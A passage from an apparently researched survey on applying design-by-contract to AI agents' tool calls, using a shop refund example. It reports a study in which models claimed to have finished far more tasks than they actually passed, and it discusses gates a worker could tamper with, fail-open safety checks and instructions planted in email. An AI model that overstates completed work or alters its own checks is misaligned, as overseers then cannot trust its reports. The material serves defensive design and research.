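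Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds at every moment while the contract is running, for any agent and any sequence of requests, including malicious ones. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models cover every state the tools can reach, that the Airlock's own control routine starts the system within the constraint and keeps it there, and that the Airlock runs as specified. A second theorem extends the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the world, on the further assumptions that the records describe the world correctly and that any state satisfying the contract is safe. A payment service that adds a hidden fee would violate the first assumption, and a contract that omitted fees would violate the second. In practice the agent must also run in a sandbox, because the models of the tools would be wrong if it could alter the shop's database directly.

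This is the strongest guarantee of the four, but so far it has the least practical evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the system in Lean, but they have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time and still do useful work at a reasonable cost. They say any such evaluation should report completed tasks as well as violations and rejected calls, so that a system cannot score well by refusing everything.

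## The view that a model is outside input, so the program bears the obligations

A contract needs two parties that can each be held to it, and a language model may not qualify as one. On this view, the program receiving a model's message should treat it like text that a stranger types into a web form. The program can assume nothing about the message, so it bears every obligation. The view draws on limits that Meyer set on design by contract early on.

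### What Meyer's method leaves out

In design by contract, only one party tests a precondition. Meyer (1992) calls this rule absolute in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, where he writes that a condition belongs either in the `require` clause or in an `if` instruction in the routine's body, "but never in both". Gotshalks names it the non-redundancy principle in the university slides *Design by Contract*.

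The client has to guarantee the condition, but it doesn't always need a test to do so. If the code computes a refund as `paid - refunded`, the refund can't exceed what is left on the order, so testing the upper limit would be redundant.

The rule makes sense given Meyer's view that an assertion violation at runtime always reveals a bug. If the programmer expects an unusual case and knows how to handle it, that case is not a violation, and the programmer should write an `if` for it. Eiffel lets programmers compile a class with its checks switched off because the checks would never fail in a correct program.

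Contracts do not cover data that comes straight from outside the program. A tutorial from Eiffel Software describes an assertion as a condition on the relationship between two software modules, and excludes the relationship between a module and a human. Gotshalks gives the example of an input routine whose precondition is that the user presses a numeric key. That precondition is wishful thinking, because nobody can guarantee which key a person will press. The remedy is an input subsystem at the edge of the program that turns unreliable messages into reliable ones. Contracts apply as usual to the code behind this filter. For a refund form, the filter would read the typed amount, reject "sixty" and -20, look up the order, and call `issue_refund` only if the amount fits the order.

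Khlebnikov and Lakos (2020), in *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation*, make the same distinction for C++. A failed check on the program's own assumptions means the software has a defect, and a failed check on input means the input is malformed. They want separate mechanisms for the two kinds of check.

### Which side of the line a model's message falls on

When ordinary code breaks a precondition, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. Nobody can do that with a model, even though its tool calls look like calls from code, with a function name and typed arguments. A developer can rewrite the prompt or switch to a better model, which may make bad calls rare, but no one can show that they have stopped. The shop should therefore expect a call for $60 when $50 is left and, by Meyer's criterion, handle it with an `if`.

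The model may also obey an instruction planted in an email, in which case the email's sender may have chosen the amount in the call. The tool is then literally receiving outside input through the model.

Unlike a keyboard, a model can read the tool's description, and it can often correct a call after an error message, as the agent did in Caldeira's banking demonstration. Writing the precondition down therefore makes calls that meet it more likely. It doesn't guarantee that every call will, so the tool still has to test the precondition.

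The non-redundancy rule fails here for a simple reason. It spares the supplier a test because the client has already made the condition true. If no client has done so and the supplier doesn't test either, the $60 refund goes through. Cok and Leino, in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, work out a replacement for routines whose callers nobody has verified. Instead of `requires`, the routine declares its condition with a new keyword, `recommends`. Callers that a verifier can analyse must still meet the condition, but the routine may not assume it. For the refund, this comes to:

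```
issue_refund (amount)
    recommends  is_approved and 0 < amount <= paid - refunded

    if this held on entry:  refunded = old refunded + amount
    if it did not:          the routine ends with an error
                            and has changed nothing
```

In Hoare's notation, `{P} body {Q}` becomes

`{true} body {if P held on entry, then Q; otherwise an error and no change}`

The precondition `true` holds in every state, so it places no obligation on an unverified caller. Gotshalks compares a routine to a person looking for work, who should avoid a job with this precondition because the supplier does everything and the client is responsible for nothing. On the view that a model is outside input, every tool the model can call has `true` as its precondition and bears all the obligations.

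Cok and Leino decided against having the compiler generate the entry test from the condition, because nested routines would repeat one another's tests and a program cannot compute some conditions in a specification. In their design, the programmer writes the test and a verifier proves that it enforces the condition. The proof matters because ordinary testing rarely reaches the branch that handles a bad call.

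### A postcondition that the model cannot influence

The model is also a supplier to the harness, and in that role the same distrust means its postcondition has to be checked. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) observe that Meyer's supplier is code, whose behaviour people can in principle know. They assume nothing about the supplier in an agent system, so they conclude that the contract can't be a precondition on the worker and has to be "a postcondition adjudicated by a party the worker cannot reach".

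Their design, the bounded loop, consists of a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker is any procedure that takes a task and may change the files in a workspace. It may also announce that it has finished, but no decision in the loop depends on the announcement. The gate is a separate check, such as a test suite, that reads the files and then passes the work, rejects it, or reports that the result is inconclusive. The budget caps the number of attempts. After a rejection the worker tries again, until the gate passes the work or the budget runs out.

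Bhardwaj and colleagues define "cannot reach" exactly. The worker and the gate must be distinct objects, the gate must not read the worker's transcript, and the gate's code must be stored where the worker has no write permission. They use the same boundary to decide whose fault a failed check is. A validation step kept in the same code repository as the work does not qualify, because a single commit can change both the work and the test that checks it. If the validator also reads a summary of the work, a persuasive summary may affect its result.

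From this they prove that a run reports success only if an append-only record contains a gate's verdict for every step. They also prove that the run ends, even if a late failure can send work back to a step that had already finished. If step i may take m_i attempts and the whole run may make R such repairs, the number of attempts is at most

`(R + 1) × (m_1 + m_2 + ... + m_n)`

With three steps of four attempts each and two repairs, the limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, and an operator can work that out before starting the run. The limit on repairs has to cover the whole run, because if each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

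These proofs guarantee only that a verdict exists. A faulty gate can still produce the wrong verdict, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found dozens of faulty gates in their own catalogue.

Their argument about the worker shows slightly less than its wording suggests. A precondition binds the client, here the harness, and the harness can check that it has given the worker a complete task. If the harness assumes nothing about the worker, it can still have a precondition, but it can't accept the worker's claim that it has met the postcondition.

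The argument also doesn't settle when the gate should run. A bounded loop's gate checks files that the worker has already written, and a bad file leads to one more attempt. But a bad refund costs the shop money, so for tool calls the gate has to check the message before any tool runs. The postcondition on the model's reply and the precondition of the tool then become the same test, which is whether the amount in the message is at most what is left on the order.

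### Who may declare the work finished

Many agent systems accept a model's report that its work is complete without verifying it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an agent harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. The harness checks that the declaration comes from a party authorized to make it, but that check doesn't establish that the work is complete.

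Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, measured how far such reports can be trusted. They ran seven models on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files, and checked the agents' claims of completion against the benchmark's own tests. The claims exceeded the passes by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 71.3% of the tasks and had a gap of 28.7 points. The two figures total 100, so it claimed to have completed every task, and its claims gave no information about which ones it had failed. The same is true of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other four models, the two figures total 86 to 93. That doesn't fit the paper's statement that every valid run without the new system ended in a claim, so the gaps for those four are less certain.

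Li and colleagues built a system called SpecHarness in which agents propose and a runtime outside the agent keeps the official record. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the task prompt, the guidelines and the agent's other instructions into a list of obligations, each linked to the passage it came from.
2. An obligation can block the agent only if the text makes it mandatory and the system has a reliable way to check it. Vague or subjective requirements stay in the prompt as advice.
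3. The agent proposes an action, a repair, or an end to the task.
4. After an action, a validator examines the effect, and the runtime records a pass or a failure. The agent cannot write to this record.
5. If something that a result depended on changes later, the result becomes stale and the validator has to run again.
6. The runtime lets the task end only when every mandatory obligation has a pass that is still fresh.

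In the shop, the record would change if a database read showed `refunded` at 50, but not if the model sent a message that the refund had gone through.

With SpecHarness, the average pass rate over the seven models rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of tasks that the system accepted although they failed the tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. The benchmark's tests weren't used to build the obligations or to give the agents feedback, so this is better evidence than SOTERIA's perfect score under its own rules. When Li and colleagues removed the runtime's control of the record, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate fell only from 85.1% to 81.6%, but wrongly accepted tasks rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. Outside sign-off therefore seems to help more with judging whether a task is done than with completing it. Much of the gain in completed work probably comes from SpecHarness's feedback and repair, whose effect the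 main comparison doesn't isolate.

On SkillsBench, SpecHarness could stop a bad action in advance for 44% of the obligations with blocking power. For the other 56%, it checked the effect afterwards. A later check is acceptable for a file that the agent can rewrite, but a shop would need its refund rules enforced before a refund is issued.

### What programs check today

If the program bears the obligations, researchers can check whether programs meet them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* checks 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model and act on its reply. The systems include coding agents, personal assistants and research tools, and total 13.4 million lines of code. Of the models' outputs, 48% decide what the program does next or run as code.

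Such programs are hard to measure because a missing check leaves no trace in the code. The researchers needed a standard that didn't come from the code, so they used four agents with separate access to information, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

1. One agent read the call site and described what the reply was for, without copying any existing check. Every statement had to stay true if someone replaced the prompt format, the parser and the guards.
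2. Another agent saw only this description. It listed the ways the reply could go wrong and the conditions that would prevent them. It kept a condition only if it could give a concrete failure that would occur without it, if the condition rejected no legitimate reply, and if the other conditions did not already imply it.
3. An agent that saw only the code listed the conditions that the program imposed.
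4. The last agent compared the two lists and marked each expected condition as satisfied or not.

Suppose that, according to its description, a refund assistant's reply selects the next action for the program to carry out. That description alone implies that the action must be one the program offered, but the code might check only that the reply parses. Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements in all. Like the agents, they could not see the code when reviewing the descriptions and the expected conditions.

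In this study, the "call" is the call to the model. Its postconditions are the tests a reply must pass before the program acts on it, so when the reply requests a tool call, they serve as the tool's precondition.

| Where the condition applies | Existing conditions that code enforces | Expected conditions not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program calls the model | 99% | 62% |
| In the prompt | 33% | 47% |
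| After the reply | 97% | 72% |

Of the 2,699 expected conditions, 63% were unmet. Code enforces nearly all the existing conditions on replies, but replies also have the most gaps. Programs often check whether a reply parses, and less often whether its content is admissible. In the most common kind of gap, which accounts for 39% of all expected conditions, the program tested the right property, but only for some values or on some paths. Most conditions in the prompt are prompt-only, the weakest of the study's three assurance levels. These include 268 conditions on form, such as the maximum length of a list, that code could have checked.

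Of the call sites, 82% had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract. The second measure is strict because a single unmet condition fails a site. Sites had between five and six expected conditions on average, so even if programs met each one independently 90% of the time, over 40% of sites would fail. The median site, a fairer measure, satisfied a third of its contract. Sites where the reply steers the program did hardly better than the rest, with 61% of conditions unmet compared with 66%.

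Some checks fail open, which means the program lets an action proceed when the check hits an error or gives no answer. One system has an optional safety gate that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The program treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request as permission, and five of the six paths through the gate's code allow the call. Two later guards would block the call if a check reported an error, but no error reaches them because the gate has already turned it into an ordinary approval. The study counts 146 gaps of this type in 30 systems. In the shop, the equivalent would be a refund check that approves the payment whenever it can't reach the database.

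### How much the gaps matter

Most of these gaps had no security consequence. The researchers started with 1,697 and excluded 83% of them, for instance because a later check stopped the bad value or because no sensitive part of the program used it. For 114 gaps, or 7%, the missing condition would have blocked or narrowed a route to harm. These amounted to 60 distinct faults, and the researchers reproduced 38 of them in running code. Some needed no attacker: one program chose a tool outside its list of candidates in all five runs, because the model made up identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue.

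The researchers then wrote a small patch for each of the 38 faults to enforce the missing condition in code. Every patch stopped the original failure, and 23 closed the fault completely. Many of the rest stayed partly open because closing them required a judgement about meaning or stronger isolation than a patch can add. In 15 of the 22 faults that never occurred in the tests, the model or a safety layer around it refused to produce the bad value. A team that relied on such refusals could lose them by switching models.

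So the 63% of conditions that were unmet aren't necessarily all dangerous. But the screening looked only for security problems and set aside gaps that would only cause a crash or a poor result, which would also matter to a customer waiting for a refund. The researchers also had to reconstruct the expected contracts, and other analysts might have included somewhat different conditions. The researchers found 48 descriptions that relied on details of the code, but excluding these changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. The trigger tests used a single model, deepseek-v4-flash, and at most ten wordings of each attempt. They show that the faults can occur, but not how often they would occur with the models these systems normally use. The study's most secure result seems to be that having checks is a poor guide to having the right ones, since this doesn't depend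 on the trigger tests.

### Letting the harness be the client

A defender of contracts can reasonably reply that the client should be the harness, not the model. The harness is ordinary code, so it can be responsible for meeting the precondition, and it can treat the model's message as data to check before calling any tool.

```
read order and amount from the model's message
if the order exists
   and order.is_approved
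   and amount > 0
   and amount <= order.paid - order.refunded
then
    order.issue_refund (amount)
else
    send the model an error that names the failed condition
```

Inside the `then` branch, the tests imply the precondition of `issue_refund`, so Hoare's rules of consequence and composition apply again. If a refund of $60 reaches the routine when $50 is left, the harness has a bug that its programmer can fix. The routine can again rely on its callers to meet the precondition, and the cashier's screen can use it under the same contract. The harness now serves as Gotshalks's input subsystem, and the model is a source of outside input.

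The reply works only if the client can evaluate the precondition, and Gotshalks makes it a rule that everything in a precondition must be available to the client. A general-purpose harness that reaches the shop through the Model Context Protocol has the tool's schema and description but not the two totals, so the filter has to be on the shop's side. The shop's server would have an outer handler that accepts any message and tests it, and an inner `issue_refund` that only the handler can call. This also removes the apparent conflict between Meyer and the protocol's rule that servers must validate all tool inputs, because the handler validates them before it calls `issue_refund`, which doesn't have to check them again.

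Timing causes more trouble. Meyer warned in 1992 that a client might test that a queue has room, then find it full at the moment of the call because another client has filled it. Refunds have the same problem. Suppose $50 is left on the $80 order and two agents each ask for $30 at the same moment. Both tests pass, both payments go out, and `refunded` reaches $90. To prevent this, the database has to carry out the test and the update as one indivisible step, which moves the test back into the routine. The non-redundancy rule then no longer holds, even between two programs that trust each other.

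The harness cannot establish that a valid call is the one the user wanted. If a customer has two approved orders, A-17 and A-71, and the model picks the wrong one, every condition holds and the shop refunds the wrong purchase. Part of what the user wants can become a condition, such as that the order belongs to the customer who has logged in, but the database doesn't record which of the two orders the customer was complaining about. The harness can also show the customer the order and the amount before paying, but confirmation by a person is far from normal practice. In the call-site study, 73% of the outputs that steered a program or ran as code never reached a person.

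The refund is also an easy case because its message has only two small arguments. The call-site study found 66 outputs that programs run as code, and no short list of tests can distinguish the script a user wanted from one that also deletes the user's files. Limiting what the script can access is more promising for these outputs. This is the capability-bound level of assurance, which programs provided for only a quarter of the conditions that required it.

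## The view that a contract with a model can hold only with a stated probability

The harness cannot test whether the customer meant order A-17 or A-71, but the shop can measure how often the model picks the right one. A third view of contracts with models is that the contract should include this rate.

A deterministic routine either meets its specification or has a bug, and one violation is enough to prove the bug. A model that picks the right order 99 times in 100 doesn't meet the condition "picks the right order", but calling it broken would put it in the same class as a model that guesses. Stating the rate distinguishes the two, and the shop can use it to choose between models or to decide how many refunds a clerk should review. A rate can also expose a change that no single error would reveal. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that routes 93% of tickets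 correctly on Monday and 71% by Wednesday, because the provider has silently updated the model.

In exchange, the shop gives up Meyer's simple fault rule. A contract that must hold on 99% of calls allows some bad ones, so showing a breach takes a long record of calls, not a single bad one.

### A success rate for each call

Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, puts a contract layer around every call to a model. The contract is still a Hoare triple, `{P} C {Q}`, but it comes with a success probability. Suppose the shop's model reads a complaint and returns an order, an amount and a reason. The call goes through these steps:

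1. The layer checks that the input has the declared type. The programmer declares types as data models whose fields have plain-language descriptions, which also guide the model.
2. It runs the preconditions, which are ordinary methods that return true or raise an error explaining what is wrong.
3. The model generates a reply of the declared type.
4. The layer runs the postconditions, for instance that the order belongs to this customer and that the reason refers to the complaint.
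5. If a condition fails and the programmer has switched on repair, the layer puts the error message in a new prompt and asks the model to try again, up to a set number of attempts. Earlier errors stay in the prompt so that the model is less likely to repeat them.
6. Whether or not the contract held, the programmer's own `forward` method runs last. After a failure, it can return a safe default.

The layer records each call as a success or a failure, and the success probability is the share of successes over a sliding window of recent calls.

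Two of these steps need care in a refund service. Repair applies to inputs as well as outputs, so if a caller leaves out the order number, the model may supply one, and the layer then treats the caller's obligation as met. The last step keeps the system running whenever a contract fails, which is safe only if `forward` declines to pay in that case.

Leoveanu-Condrei also claims that two agents that satisfy the same set of contracts are equivalent with respect to those contracts, and differ only in success rate, cost, and capacity to meet more complex conditions. Hoare allowed a similar substitution for proved subroutines, but replacing an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time with one that succeeds 95% of the time changes what can be concluded about the larger program. The two rates are also comparable only if both agents handled the same mix of requests. The paper reports no experiments,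 so it doesn't show how often repair works or what it costs.

### Hard and soft conditions over a whole session

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the contract from one call to a session of many steps. The contract has preconditions on the starting state, invariants on every state, and limits on actions, such as a spending cap. Each invariant or limit is either hard, such as a ban on leaking personal data, or soft, such as a requirement on tone or response time. A soft condition can have a recovery procedure, a short sequence of corrective actions.

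An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract over T steps if both of these statements are true, given that the preconditions held at the start:

```
Hard:  with probability at least p,
       H(t) = 1 at every step t from 0 to T

Soft:  with probability at least p,
       whenever S(t) < 1 - δ,
       S(t') ≥ 1 - δ at some step t' from t to t + k,
       and no later than T
```

- `H(t)` and `S(t)` are the shares of hard and soft conditions that hold at step t.
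- `p` is the minimum probability of each guarantee. Bhardwaj suggests at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says 0.90 may do for an agent that only advises.
- `δ` (delta) is the share of soft conditions that may fail at a step without any need for recovery.
- `k` is the number of steps allowed for recovery.
- `T` is the session length. It isn't in the name, but a longer session makes the same p harder to reach.

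With ten soft conditions, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, one broken soft condition is within tolerance. If two fail at step 5, at least nine must hold again by step 8. The agent may then lapse again at step 9, so it can be out of tolerance for three steps in every four and still satisfy the definition. A lapse at the last step always violates the soft guarantee, because no steps remain for recovery.

Even the hard conditions hold only with probability p. If p is 0.99, one session in 100 may leak personal data. "Hard" means that no later recovery excuses a violation, but violations can still occur.

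Later paraphrases change the definition. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj describes k as a number of consecutive observations over which the success rate must exceed p, and δ as a ceiling on a measure of behavioural drift. A sequel published in August 2026 keeps the original definition and corrects another misreading, that soft compliance may never fall short by more than δ. That requirement would be much stricter and make k redundant.

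### What the sessions measured

Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, seven models from six vendors each gave financial advice in 60 sessions of six turns. In half the sessions, the prompt contained the contract's rules, a monitor checked every turn, and the agent had one chance to correct a soft violation. The other sessions had neither rules nor correction. GPT-4o-mini judged the turns against twelve conditions.

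On average, 97.3% of hard conditions held with a contract and 96.1% without. The gain was statistically significant for only two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor logged hard violations without blocking or repairing them, so the gain may have come from putting the rules in the prompt.

Soft conditions, by contrast, held less often with a contract (82.9%) than without one (98.2%). Sessions with a contract had about six violations each, compared with 0.1 in sessions without. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen. But the paper also states that the same evaluator scored both groups, so it should have found the hidden violations in the sessions without a contract too. The sequel says instead that the baseline detects almost no violations by construction. If the same evaluator scored both groups,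 agents with contracts broke more soft conditions, but if the sequel is right, the comparison doesn't measure behaviour.

The evidence for recovery is also weak. Switching recovery off lowered Bhardwaj's composite reliability index by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the compliance scores and the number of soft violations stayed the same, to the last reported digit, for all four models in that test. The index includes successful recovery as a component, so removing recovery lowers it even if nothing else changes.

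These averages also do not estimate the probability p in the definition, which is the share of sessions with no hard violation. Under contract, Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.6% of its hard conditions, but this does not mean p is about 0.95, because the figure counts conditions rather than sessions. The model still averaged 1.93 hard violations per session.

### From one call to forty

Suppose a condition holds on 99% of calls, and failures are independent. The probability that it holds on every call in a 40-call session is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of such sessions contain a failure. For 99% of these sessions to be free of failures, the model could fail on only about one in 4,000 calls.

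Bhardwaj relies on recovery to slow this decline. Over 100 steps at 99% compliance per step, the probability of unbroken compliance is only 0.37. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance of an unrepaired one is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5%. Recovery cuts the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.05%, but the decay stays exponential. Bhardwaj describes it as linear, though the linear formula is only a lower bound on the probability of success. The 95% recovery rate is an assumption. In an experiment with twelve-turn sessions, the reported rate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. Recovery also cannot reverse some actions, such as a refund the customer has already spent.

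The figure of 0.67 is correct only if the calls fail independently. Without that assumption, the probability that all 40 calls succeed can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.99. It is 0.60 if no two failures occur in the same session, since 40% of sessions (40 × 1%) then contain one, and 0.99 if all the failures occur in the same 1% of sessions.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), who also designed the bounded loop, measured how failures combine in practice. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent hands its work to another, and scored every task with ordinary code instead of a model. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran the same small model, mistral-small-24b. The first agent failed 39.4% of these tasks and the second failed 37.2%.

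| Outcome with the same model twice | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Multiplying success rates therefore underestimated the reliability of a chain in which both steps must succeed, and the same method would overestimate the reliability of a backup. A shop that added a second copy of the model in case the first failed would expect both to fail on about 15% of tasks, but the figure could be more than twice that.

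In a handoff, the first agent's error may cause the second's, but agents also tended to fail the same tasks when three of them worked separately without seeing one another's work. Two agents running the same model both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that either of them failed, compared with 90% in the handoff. Replacing the second agent in the handoff with a different model reduced the overlap to 74% or 79%, depending on the model. Choosing a model from another vendor made no consistent difference. The replacements also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully show whether the overlap fell because they failed in different ways or at different rates.

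Bhardwaj and colleagues then derive a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the agents' failures are related. They measure how often single agents, pairs and triples succeed, then use a linear program to find the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. For four agents on 717 tasks, this minimum was 24.6% using singles and pairs, and 41.2% with triples added. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. A team that can run the whole system can measure the overall success rate directly, and a standard lower confidence bound from the same 717 tasks is about 50%. For the shop, the simplest approach is to treat a whole session as one trial.

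### How many clean runs make a verdict

Suppose the shop tests n independent sessions and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The shop therefore needs about 300 sessions without a failure to put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, or 473 sessions if one fails. Establishing the rate of one failure in 4,000 calls would take about 12,000 calls without a failure.

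By the same calculation, GPT-5.2's perfect hard compliance in 30 sessions with a contract shows only that fewer than about 10% of such sessions would contain a hard violation, which is far too weak to establish a p of 0.99.

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents, turns such counts into verdicts. It runs a scenario many times, computes a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, and compares the interval with a threshold:

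- *Pass* if the whole interval is at or above the threshold.
- *Fail* if the whole interval is below it.
- *Inconclusive* if the interval contains the threshold with room on both sides, in which case the team needs more trials.

Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. After 50 trials the interval starts at about 79%, and after 100 at about 83%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes. With a threshold of 99%, this rule needs 381 clean trials instead of 299, mainly because it uses a two-sided interval. One failed scenario fails a suite, and one inconclusive scenario prevents it from passing.

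Bhardwaj estimates that checking each new version with 100 trials in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a trial. AgentAssay can reduce the number of trials by updating the evidence after each one and stopping once it clearly favours either an acceptable rate or one that is worse by a set margin. In experiments with five models and 7,605 trials in total, this method reduced the number of trials by 78%.

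A verdict depends on accurate scoring. When a model judges the results, AgentAssay measures how often the agent passes that model's check. If the judge misses half of all violations, an agent that fails 2% of the time appears to fail 1%. Missing results can also distort the rate. In one part of the August study, 1,365 of 2,000 tasks produced no usable reply. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the results from the remaining 635 as merely descriptive, because the model might well have failed the tasks that produced no usable reply.

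### Chosen inputs and irreversible actions

A failure rate is an average over the tested inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Even if 300 ordinary complaints lead to no wrong refund, some sentence may produce one nearly every time, and an attacker who finds it can keep sending it. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this limit and define a certificate as applying only to one mix of tasks, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents.

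Adding attacks to the test helps against similar attacks. In 720 of the sessions for the original paper, Bhardwaj inserted hostile or contradictory instructions at the third turn. Afterwards, agents with contracts had average hard compliance of 91.1% to 100%, depending on the model and the attack. But the prompts were prepared in advance, so the test didn't cover an attacker who keeps trying prompts until one succeeds.

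Even an accurate error rate is of limited use when an action can't be undone. At a 1% error rate, a shop that pays 100,000 refunds makes about 1,000 wrong payments, and the rate doesn't limit the size of any of them. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) points out that blocking a legitimate action does harm, but a person can review and reverse that decision, whereas the harm from a wrongly allowed action may be permanent.

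Defenders of rates can accept both objections because they don't have to leave the hard conditions to chance. A deterministic check outside the model can refuse every refund above the limit, whatever the input, while the rate describes what that check cannot test. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the check enforcement and the rate certification, and note that neither implies the other. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) makes a similar separation within the contract. Its contracts accept any of a class of outcomes, including a justified refusal to decide or a handover to a person, and can keep the agent's limits in a separate document with its own version number.

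This answers the objections for the refund limit, which a program can test, but not for the choice between orders A-17 and A-71. A payment on the wrong order may be as hard to undo as one that is too large, yet the requirement to choose the right order can be met only at some rate.

One remedy is to have a person review refunds before they are paid. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) gives each proposed action one of three verdicts: allow, deny or require review. The shop can use the measured error rate to help decide where review is worthwhile. If the model picks the wrong order in 1% of cases and an unreviewed refund averages $40, errors put about 40 cents per refund at risk, which the shop can compare with the cost of a clerk's time. That estimate assumes honest customers. Someone who learns to steer the model towards the more expensive order can do so every time, so the shop also needs an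 enforced cap on what one customer can receive without review.

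## Whether conditions on single calls are enough: invariants and call order

Preconditions and postconditions cover one call at a time. The shop also needs conditions that span many calls: `refunded` must never exceed `paid`, and a confirmation must follow every refund. In Eiffel, a class invariant can enforce the first, but only because an object's fields can be changed only by its class's own routines. Tools seldom have that protection for the data they change.

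### Why an invariant holds in Eiffel

In Eiffel, only the routines of class `ORDER` can change `refunded`. If each of them preserves the invariant, every caller can rely on it without checking. *Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) compares this to a shared office kitchen with a sign asking people to leave it as they would like to find it. Anyone may make a mess while cooking, as long as they clean up before the next person comes in.

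The reasoning fails when another object can change the same data. Meyer describes a bank account with a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance, which must equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. If another object also has a reference to the deposit list, it can add a deposit of 80 without updating the balance. Every routine has preserved the invariant of its own class, but the account's balance is now wrong. Meyer's remedy is to let only the account's class call the operations that change the list.

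Tools mostly act on databases, mailboxes and folders that other programs and people also change. Suppose the customer's bank reverses the $80 payment after the shop has refunded $30, and the accounting software sets `paid` to 0. The invariant that `refunded` never exceeds `paid` is now false, although `issue_refund` has no bug. The database could reject any write that breaks the invariant, whichever program sends it. The database would then own the state, as the object does in Eiffel, but here the check would only prevent the records from showing that the payment was reversed.

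### Two refunds at once

Suppose a customer has paid $80 for an order and received a $30 refund, and two agents each request a refund of the remaining $50. The tool reads the total refunded so far, checks the precondition, issues the refund, and then writes the new total.

| Step | First call | Second call | Stored `refunded` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 30, finds $50 left | | 30 |
| 2 | | Reads 30, finds $50 left | 30 |
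| 3 | Pays $50, writes 30 + 50 | | 80 |
| 4 | | Pays $50, writes 30 + 50 | 80 |

The customer has now received $130 back on an $80 order, and the shop has no record of the $50 it lost. Both preconditions were still true when the tool tested them. Both postconditions pass because each call started from 30 and ended at 80, and the invariant passes because 80 ≤ 80.

The database can prevent this by testing and updating in one step:

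```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 50
WHERE  id = 'A-17' AND approved AND refunded + 50 <= paid
```

The database applies such updates to a row one at a time, so the value is already 80 when the second update runs, and that update changes nothing. The tool pays only if its update changed the row. If the payment fails, the tool subtracts the $50 it had added.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares checking a condition before a write with including the condition in the write itself. The tests covered sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and forced another program's change between the check and the write. Checking first produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. Including the condition in the write produced none in 3,520 trials. The collisions were staged,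 so these figures don't show how often agents collide in practice.

A common alternative is to refuse the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. In the staged trials, this was as safe as the explicit condition, but it blocked 80% of the actions that a harmless change had interrupted, while the explicit condition blocked none. The version number also has to come from the harness's own record. When Zheng and colleagues took it from the model's message, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some small models wrote a number they had not been shown and it happened to match the new version. The explicit condition protects only what it mentions, and all five hazards that the researchers placed outside the declared conditions got past it.

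An attacker can also exploit the gap, for instance by swapping a configuration file after the agent has checked it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces 66 tasks to study this problem. Rewriting prompts, monitoring state for changes and fusing tools reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

### When the whole task is the unit

Checking and acting in one step protects a single call, but some failures involve several calls that are each correct. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records such a failure on a live cluster of servers. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of a program, while another was making a trial copy of one of these services. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy was left running the faulty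 version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have been sound. A check inside the copying step would not have prevented the failure, because the original was still faulty at that moment and the check would have passed.

Databases prevent this with transactions, which group several operations so that the result is the same as if the transactions had run one after another. A database can lock everything a transaction touches until it ends, or check for conflicts at the end and restart the transaction if there are any. Both methods are designed for transactions that take milliseconds, but an agent's task takes minutes. On ten tasks with frequent conflicts, locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents in turn. Restarting was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

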